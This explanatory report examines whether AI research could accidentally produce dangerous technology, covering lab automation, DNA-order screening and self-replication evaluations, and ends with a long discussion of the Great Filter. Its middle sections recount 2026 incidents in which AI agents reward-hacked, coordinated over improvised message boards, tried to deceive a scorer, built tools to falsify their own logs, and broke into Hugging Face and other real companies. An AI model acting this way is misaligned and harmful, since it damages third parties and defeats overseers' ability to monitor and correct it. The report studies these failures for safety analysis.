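Some laboratories can already carry out simple tasks without human involvement. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes until they absorbed light in the same way as a target colour. It completed six runs of 48 rounds each, taking more than 24 hours in total. Within each run, no person chose a mixture, poured a liquid or took a measurement. The task involved only a few dyes and one measuring instrument.

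### Will physical work remain the bottleneck?

Many researchers expect physical work to hold AI back for a long time. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in biomedicine, unlike mathematics, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. The Ginkgo laboratory could test thousands of recipes at once, but GPT-5 could learn from the results only six times in six months.

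Laboratory machines also limit what an AI system can make. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an automated laboratory depends on much more than a language model. Some laboratories connect their instruments well but can perform only a narrow range of movements, while others have more dexterous robots that are hard to connect to an AI system. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off across eight decades of automated experiments, in which systems have gained reasoning ability but lost contact with the physical world.

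AI systems are also still poor at deciding what to do after an experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of laboratories working on drugs and genetics, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40 per cent of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratories actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible plan. The agents were weak at judging what mattered, though they usually interpreted the earlier experiments well and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

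This would make an AI system slower to correct a failing design, but also slower to recognise a danger, as with the agents that attempted the NeurIPS questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The first sign of an unknown hazard might well look like one of these.

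The best evidence on the other side comes from *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Existing self-driving laboratories can run only the kinds of experiment that engineers built them for, and specialists need a lot of time to set up a new kind. The system in the paper does much of this engineering itself. A researcher supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the room and details of the equipment. The system then builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, works out which abilities are missing, and practises the movements in the simulation before trying them on a real robot.

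In one test, a robot had to load a plate into an instrument whose drawer was made for human hands. It had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull the drawer along its track without forcing it, and place the plate inside with an error of less than a millimetre. The AI agent learned to use cameras and force sensors to adjust the robot's movements. Once a movement works reliably, the system saves it as an ordinary program that the robot can run without the agent.

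Such a program puts a small piece of tacit knowledge in written form, so a laboratory can copy a manual skill as a file instead of teaching it to each technician. Bai and colleagues intend other laboratories to reuse these skills, although those laboratories will often have to adapt them to different equipment.

They also tested the whole process by making tiny light-emitting crystals. The system prepared the samples with 236 commands to a liquid-handling machine, then moved them between instruments in 19 robotic stages. A person had to supply information at the start and approve the plan, and could stop the work at any time. The crystals then took eight hours to grow, a time that better planning would not have shortened.

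Paying for laboratory services is another way around the bottleneck. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its robotic laboratory to customers, who can describe an experiment in plain language and get an immediate price from an AI agent, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. An autonomous AI system with a budget might therefore be able to commission experiments without owning equipment, if the people who control the laboratory and the money allow it.

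For now, few companies see much benefit from AI in laboratory work. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, cited in the same report, 54 per cent said AI was delivering value in regulatory paperwork, but only 1 per cent said so for laboratory experiments. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty, whose company depends on selling such experiments, told Buntz she doubts they will ever become unnecessary. Her view is compatible with the case for automation, because experiments could remain essential even if people no longer perform them.

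Present evidence suggests that automation is removing the need for manual work and specialist engineering faster than it is removing the need to wait for results. Physical work should therefore continue to limit how many designs an AI system can test and how often it could stumble on something dangerous. This limit offers less protection once a useful product exists, because companies have a strong incentive to manufacture it. Each task that moves from a technician to a robot also removes a person who might notice something wrong.

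### The screening of DNA orders

Biology has one checkpoint between the digital design and the physical object that doesn't depend on anyone in the laboratory. Most researchers order synthetic DNA from specialised companies instead of making it themselves. Many of these companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Gammack, who works for a supplier, wants legal rules for screening because companies that skip the checks can win orders from those that do them.

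In the United States, this screening was largely voluntary until late 2026. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that ties it to federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The policy also requires benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

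The policy won't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals using private money. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. The Senate version would direct the government to require screening from all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

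Other countries' rules matter too, because customers can order DNA from abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the effect of American rules abroad, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Hopkins also describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

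Experts have mostly welcomed the new policy. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but worries about funding for the agency that must carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards screening as one tool among many and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. The screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, researchers reported that it had missed some sequences redesigned by AI, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

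Screening could prevent some accidents. If an AI system unknowingly included part of a known toxin in a design for a medicine, the supplier's software might flag it before anyone made the DNA. But an order for an entirely new kind of harmful sequence would probably pass both parts of the check, because the sequence would match nothing in the database and the customer would have an honest purpose. DNA screening also doesn't cover materials such as the hull coating or the reflective particle.

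### Software needs no laboratory

A dangerous program could be made and released much more easily than a dangerous material. It needs computing power instead of raw materials, is easy to copy, and may need only an internet connection to be released. An AI system that writes software can also test and correct it without waiting for a robot or a chemical reaction. To cause physical harm, though, a program would have to affect machines that already do something important, such as those that run a power grid.

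A program that could copy itself to new computers would also be hard to withdraw, like an escaped organism. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models have the abilities needed to do this. The tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's own files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying time on a cloud provider's computers.

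In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The institute ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible. The models did best at simplified versions of the early tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies and keep them running.

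In the real world, a model would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four stages, independently of the others, it would complete the whole sequence about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would risk detection. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model that succeeds at every separate task might still be unable to complete the whole sequence.

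The institute judged in its report that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025. Models had improved rapidly before then, so it may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. The tests also measured only what a model could do when asked. At the time of the report, there was no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked.

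## Do AI systems take harmful steps that nobody asked for?

The argument's third premise is that an AI system that reached a dangerous technology would go ahead with it even though no human wanted the harm. Until 2026, the evidence came mostly from theory and small experiments, such as the game-playing agent that ignored the coin. In July of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had asked them to. These cases show what capable systems do when a forbidden step would help with a task, though nobody died and the agents made no new material or organism.

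Researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour, and they usually explain it by two mechanisms, one arising from how developers train AI systems and the other from planning itself.

### Rewards for any route that works

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker often scores only the result, so if an agent passes by a method its developers would have forbidden, training strengthens that method just as it would a legitimate one. Researchers call this "reward hacking".

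OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives two examples from the training of the models involved in the July break-in. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access, copied the original, and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time from there, and also earned a reward.

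Faulty tasks that can't be solved without cheating make the problem worse. If an agent tries such a task a thousand times and succeeds once, by cheating, training strengthens only the cheating, because the other 999 attempts earn no reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but admits that its training runs are too large for it to catch them all. When it reviewed one of the runs that had produced the main model in the break-in, it found that the agents' forbidden probing of their surroundings had increased as training went on.

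A score can also cause harm without any cheating if it leaves out something important, such as the plankton in the hull-coating example.

### Steps that suit almost any goal

The second mechanism would operate even if every score were perfect. Extra money, computing power, information or access usually helps an agent achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is. A system looking for a better battery and one looking for a cancer drug could both use a larger laboratory. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence", because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. A system can resist this pressure if it gives enough weight to staying within its permissions.

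Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a small but clear example. A Claude model had decided to upload software to a public library of programs. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. These all failed, and it eventually found an email provider it could use. Nobody had mentioned money in the task, and the model needed it only to buy the phone number.

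### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. The fullest account of how OpenAI's agents attacked the company is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the required answer. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for downloading software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had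 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon formed something like an organisation. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. The agents agreed on signals for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. Some acted as recruiters, persuading others to give up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn from the result.

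Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had found their answers, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

This effort led agents to attack Hugging Face in search of private data that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and the next day about 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process data for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

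Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 expressed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared equipment or login details that might be generally useful, as instrumental convergence would predict. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

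OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for ready-made solutions more. The difference matters little for the third premise, since in both versions the agent damaged Hugging Face as a means of passing a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. A few showed some restraint. One called the activity malicious and refused to join. While the group was breaking into a company's servers, another agent wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to data, and a third vetoed the idea as manipulative.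 Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

OpenAI staff were slow to understand what was happening. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the improvised message board, but they advised that the test could continue. In early July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests within days. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

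The independent investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential material from their report. They had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. There was too much text for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent, to analyse most of it. They noticed that its analysis tended to favour the agents. The number of agents and the damage done are fairly well established, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own records, but claims about most agents' reasoning are less certain.

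### Agents that thought the targets were imaginary

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In each run the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests.

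In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, so it found the real company online and obtained access to several hundred rows of its data. The model eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

The run with the phone number led to the second breach. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had never heard of, and Claude used login details from that system to go further into the company's network.

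In the third case, an unreleased model searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

The earliest of these breaches took place in April, and Anthropic discovered them all in late July. The two organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

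That description is fair for most of the runs, but they are still relevant to accidental invention, because the by-product route requires only that a system overlook a danger. Mythos 5 had good evidence that its surroundings were real and explained it away. A research system told that its samples are harmless could dismiss an odd measurement in the same way. The second breach also harmed strangers who were not part of the plan, as an accidental release would.

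Improvised message boards like the one at OpenAI have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Wijk and colleagues mention this briefly, citing a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

### Did the agents invent anything?

The agents produced things that no human had specified. At OpenAI they found flaws in widely used software that its makers didn't know about. They also developed tools for falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small tests of these tools. By the definition used here, the agents originated all of this.

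However, the AI systems did not invent a new kind of technology in these incidents. Human hackers also look for unknown flaws, falsify records and use stolen passwords. OpenAI concluded that groups of agents greatly increase what an attacker can do but "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Anthropic's models used even more familiar methods, exploiting weak passwords and other basic security gaps. These incidents are therefore poor evidence for the second premise, that AI research would reach a catastrophic technology.

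The most original thing the agents produced was probably their organisation. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to settings without one. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it worked. For instance, an agent that deliberately ended its own attempt could send the others information about the scorer that agents still working could not see. This is the best real example so far of the third accidental route, in which many systems together produce a result that nobody chose.

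The group was also often wrong. Some agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping it hosted the machines used in their test, but the investigators found no good reason to believe it did. Others claimed, on very little evidence, to have found a pattern in when their machines restarted, and the next restarts disproved it. By 13 July the group had still not found a reliable way to deceive the imaginary scorer. A hundred agents carrying out a complicated plan based on a mistaken idea would be worrying in a chemistry laboratory.

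### How much depends on the test conditions

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that required three unusual things at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products, to measure what the models could do. In a test it built afterwards, the instructions and software from those products cut the agents' tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. Another safeguard, a second model that reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but it would be surprising if the safeguards made no difference.

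The agents had also been told to hack. For an agent that is already attacking one computer, attacking another is a small change, whereas a system designing batteries starts from a peaceful task. And in all of Anthropic's cases, a human error had made the harmful step possible.

Much of this is right, and the incidents shouldn't be treated as typical of AI systems in ordinary use. But the point about hacking tests is weaker than it looks, because the behaviour at OpenAI began during ordinary, harmless tasks that included no instruction to attack anything. On 8 May, an agent that was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to break through the shared software service to get them, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a file about proteins left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Such notes grew into the first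 message board, and by 26 May agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

The three unusual conditions may not be very unusual either. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many problems in real research have no solution, or can't be solved with the available equipment. Companies want agents to persist because it makes them useful, and they increasingly run many agents together. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though most were presumably much less serious.

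Accidents also normally have mundane causes. Castle Bravo combined a wrong forecast with a badly chosen site, and its fallout was still harmful. A disaster that requires impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a misunderstanding between two companies can happen wherever all three occur together. The sceptics' list of causes is useful mainly because people can fix each one.

How much the fixes help will depend on how many agents companies run and where they apply the fixes. If a company cuts the rate of break-ins a hundredfold but then runs a hundred times as many agents, the total number of break-ins stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges that research and testing often lack the safeguards of its commercial products, and an AI system working on new inventions would more likely run in a research setting than in a customer's chat window. Since the attack, OpenAI has been extending automatic monitoring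 of its agents' reasoning to research, with staff on call day and night. It says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The incidents provide less evidence for the third premise, which concerns the size of the harm. Breaking into a company to pass a test is wrong, but far less harmful than releasing something that could kill millions. One agent at Hugging Face could have restarted or deleted the company's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it continued with the rest of the attack. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Such systems might refuse an obviously catastrophic step, but this kind of restraint would prevent only the harms that a system recognises. The independent investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's agents would have done worse things in other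 circumstances.

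## What is the Great Filter, and does it show that danger lies ahead?

Human civilisation is the only one we know of, and no invention has ruined it so far. Supporters of the Great Filter argument look beyond Earth for evidence, and take the apparent absence of alien civilisations as a clue to what usually happens to species like ours.

The absence is puzzling because life has had so much time and space to spread. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), most estimates of how long a civilisation would need to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years. The galaxy is roughly a thousand times older than that. The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between the many places where life could arise and the absence of any sign of other civilisations.

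### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Great Filter* (1998), turned this puzzle into an argument about humanity's future. He begins with life on Earth, which has spread almost everywhere it can survive because the organisms that spread leave more descendants. Expansion can continue even when some groups opt out, as it did when Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time and competing peoples in Europe carried on. In the same way, a few colonists could start an expansion into space even if nearly all our descendants preferred to stay at home. Hanson gives humanity a better than one in a thousand chance of starting such an expansion within a million years.

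Such an expansion should be visible. Colonists would want energy and raw materials, so they might surround stars with solar collectors or take planets apart, and either would change the light that reaches us. Astronomers see nothing like this and can explain the stars and galaxies they observe as lifeless physical objects. Hanson concludes that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced a lasting expansion.

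He then lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that can copy itself, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. organisms with many cells
7. animals with large brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. expansion through space

If every step were fairly easy, the sky would be full of colonies, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson called this obstacle, which may span several steps, the Great Filter. The filter is early if it acts before a species reaches our stage and late if it acts afterward. Biologists have plausible explanations for each step in our past, and technological optimists have plausible reasons to expect that we will complete the last step, colonizing space, but these accounts cannot all be right. The easier the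 past steps were, the worse our prospects are, because more of the filter must then lie ahead.

Even a mostly early filter could leave humanity in serious trouble. In one of Hanson's examples, eleven obstacles each stop about 99 per cent of candidates. Together they let through one candidate in 10²², which would be enough to explain a billion trillion empty stars. Ten of the obstacles are behind us in this example, but we still have only a 1 per cent chance of getting past the last.

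Explanations based on how aliens behave are vulnerable to exceptions. If a million civilisations reached our stage and 99 per cent destroyed themselves, 10,000 would survive, and a single one could fill the galaxy. The idea that advanced civilisations become peaceful and lose interest in growth has the same weakness, since nearly all of them would have to do so and never change their minds. Hanson suspects that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, which he thinks scientists understand least.

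### Is the sky really empty?

Hanson also considers ways astronomers could be misreading the sky. Travel between stars may be impossible in practice, or advanced structures may happen to look natural. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops a version of the second idea, in which machines spread through space without making changes large enough for us to see. An empty-looking sky would then be weak evidence that nobody is expanding. The paper recommends looking for faint traces and for alien objects nearby, for example in photographs of the Moon.

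Hanson's argument concerns alien colonies, which should be much harder to miss than radio signals. Radio silence is less surprising because, as searchers often point out, they have examined only a tiny part of the places and frequencies where a signal might be. For evidence about colonies, Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. The survey could not rule out more modest colonies, so the evidence is considerably stronger against galaxy-wide engineering than against less conspicuous civilisations.

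### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In a 2008 essay, *Where Are They?*, Bostrom applied Hanson's reasoning to the search for life. He hoped that probes would find nothing on Mars. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," he wrote, in a passage that *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* quotes at length.

If life had started independently on two planets of the same star, it would probably start easily and be common in the universe. The difficulty of starting life could then no longer explain why we see no alien civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) explains that finding bacteria would still leave the later evolutionary steps as candidates for an early filter, while finding complex animals would rule out many of those steps too.

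Suppose, for illustration, that an astronomer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the filter is the origin of life, 30 per cent that it is a later evolutionary step, and 10 per cent that it lies in our future. Finding bacteria on Mars would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance of a future filter to 25 per cent (10 out of the remaining 40). If fossils of complex animals also ruled out two-thirds of the later evolutionary possibilities, that chance would rise to 50 per cent. These discoveries would be bad news only because they would make it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us.

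The inference depends on life having begun independently on Earth and Mars. Rocks can travel between planets, and Hanson notes that if microbes travelled with them, we would learn little from Martian life about how easily life begins.

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues the opposite, that finding life elsewhere would be good news. He thinks the filter is the combined effect of many hazards, from volcanoes to war, that threaten life throughout its history. He doubts that any single hazard could stop nearly every species at the same stage. He suggests that the share of species surviving n threats falls roughly as 1/n², a pattern first noticed in the number of papers scientists publish. On this view, complex life elsewhere would show that living things can survive a long series of dangers.

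Peacock is right that the filter need not be a single event, but Bostrom's definition already allows for several improbable steps. The chance of survival in Peacock's formula also falls too slowly to explain an empty galaxy. With the constants he uses for scientific papers, about 0.6 per cent of species would survive ten threats, and a species would have to face roughly 24,000 before its chances dropped to one in a billion. If the threats were independent and a species had even odds of surviving each, thirty would be enough. And if we learned that many species survive the early threats, the later ones would have to explain more of the galaxy's emptiness, as Bostrom fears.

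### Five locks in an hour

How long a step took can be a poor guide to how hard it was. Life appeared on Earth within perhaps half a billion years of the planet cooling, and many people take this as a sign that life starts easily. Hanson uses an example about locks to show why this reasoning can fail.

Suppose you have one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two such dials, and so on up to five, so each lock takes about ten times as long as the one before. You will open all five in roughly one of every 10,000 attempts. The last column of the table shows the average time each lock takes in those successful attempts.

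| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard to open as the four-dial lock, yet in successful attempts each takes about a quarter of an hour. An attempt fails if either lock takes more than an hour, so only unusually lucky attempts succeed. A harder lock makes success rarer but does not make the successful attempts slower.

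Observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded, which is the same selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described. Life could therefore have appeared early on Earth even if it almost never appears elsewhere. In this model, a hard step is one that usually takes much longer than the time available. If there are n hard steps and a planet stays habitable for a time T, the chance of completing them all is proportional to Tⁿ, and each takes about T/(n + 1) on the planets that succeed. We can therefore use the timing of past events to roughly estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard any of them was.

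### Were there any hard steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this model in 1983 because of a coincidence. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years, although there was no obvious reason for evolution and the Sun to have similar timescales. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On the few planets where it evolves in time, it would then tend to appear after a large part of the available time had passed.

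Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose instead that each major step became likely once the environment allowed it. Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life for most of its history, partly because there was too little oxygen. On this account, humans appeared late because the conditions they needed took that long to develop.

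Mills and colleagues examine the five steps that earlier researchers suggested most often: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the lock example would predict. Each also seems to have happened only once, which biologists often treat as a sign that a step is improbable. But a step might look unique because other lineages that took it have died out. They say they have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it.

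If they are right, one of the main reasons for believing in an early filter becomes weaker. By Hanson's reasoning, that should make us more worried about the future. But at least part of the filter could still lie behind us, because few planets may have a geological history that produces the right conditions in the right order before their star becomes too hot.

### How uncertainty can remove the paradox

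Sandberg and colleagues question whether the empty sky should surprise us at all. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fractions of those habitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then a civilisation we could detect. L is how many years such a civilisation lasts. Researchers usually enter one best guess for each factor, which treats each value as if it were known exactly.

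A simplified example shows how misleading it can be to use a single estimate for each factor. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability of an empty galaxy is then practically zero, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

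Sandberg and colleagues applied the same method to the real equation in two ways. They first drew values at random from other researchers' published estimates. They then used their own ranges, which were much wider for the origin of life. Nobody knows how the first living things formed, so they gave the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Finally, they updated the second set of results to account for astronomers' failure to find signs of other civilizations.

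| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after finding nobody at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their own ranges, if nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

When a product of several factors turns out to be smaller than expected, we should mostly lower our estimate of the factor we know least about, just as a mechanic suspects an untested part before a well-tested one. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, so the empty sky mainly suggests that life is rare. If nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, the middle estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the estimate for how long civilisations last, which bears on humanity's future, stays at about a million years.

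Sandberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct. They expect this to hold unless scientists narrow the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten, or become extremely unsure whether civilisations are detectable. Finding that life began independently on Mars could narrow the uncertainty that far. Their argument is compatible with Bostrom's hope that Mars is lifeless, because finding such life would remove much of the uncertainty that makes the empty sky unsurprising.

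Their figures depend on a very wide range of guesses about how life begins, which nobody understands, and another team could reasonably choose a narrower range. But when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41 per cent. To find the silence deeply puzzling, someone would have to claim to know quite a lot about how life begins.

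### Does our own existence count as evidence?

The calculation does not count our own existence as evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to count it, and the choice of method can completely change the answer.

Suppose someone secretly tosses a fair coin, creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads, and tells them how the experiment works. You are one of the people created. Under the self-indication assumption, you should give more weight to possibilities that contain more people you could be, so heads is twice as likely as tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random person among those who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class. You would have been one of the people created whichever way the coin landed, so heads and tails remain equally likely.

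Now suppose that an early filter would leave one planet at our stage, while a late filter would leave 1,000, nearly all of which later fail. Before taking our own existence into account, the two possibilities seem equally likely. The self-indication assumption multiplies each by the number of planets where we could find ourselves:

late : early = (1/2 × 1,000) : (1/2 × 1) = 1,000 : 1

The chance of a late filter rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything about biology, war or technology. If the reference class for the self-sampling assumption contains only observers at our stage, the odds stay even, because a randomly chosen member of that class is certain to be at our stage in both cases.

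A wider reference class gives a different result. Suppose it also includes people who live after a civilisation has spread through space, and that under an early filter there would be 1,000 of these later people for each person at our stage. Only one observer in 1,001 would then live as early as we do, whereas under a late filter nearly everyone would. Our early position therefore again favours the late filter, by about 1,000 to 1. This is a version of the "doomsday argument", in which our early place in history is evidence that few people will come after us.

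Katja Grace developed the link between these assumptions and the filter in her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. She compared three principles for reasoning about one's own existence and found that they generally imply a greater risk of extinction than people would otherwise estimate. The self-sampling assumption was the exception, since its results depended on how she applied it. She noted that at most one of the three principles can be correct.

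Hanson had favoured the self-indication assumption partly because it blocks the usual doomsday argument. But in *Very Bad News*, a response to Grace's work, he wrote that "given a great filter, self-indication implies doom". This reasoning seems to hold if you accept the assumption. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* began as an objection to the reasoning, but its author later decided that the argument works.

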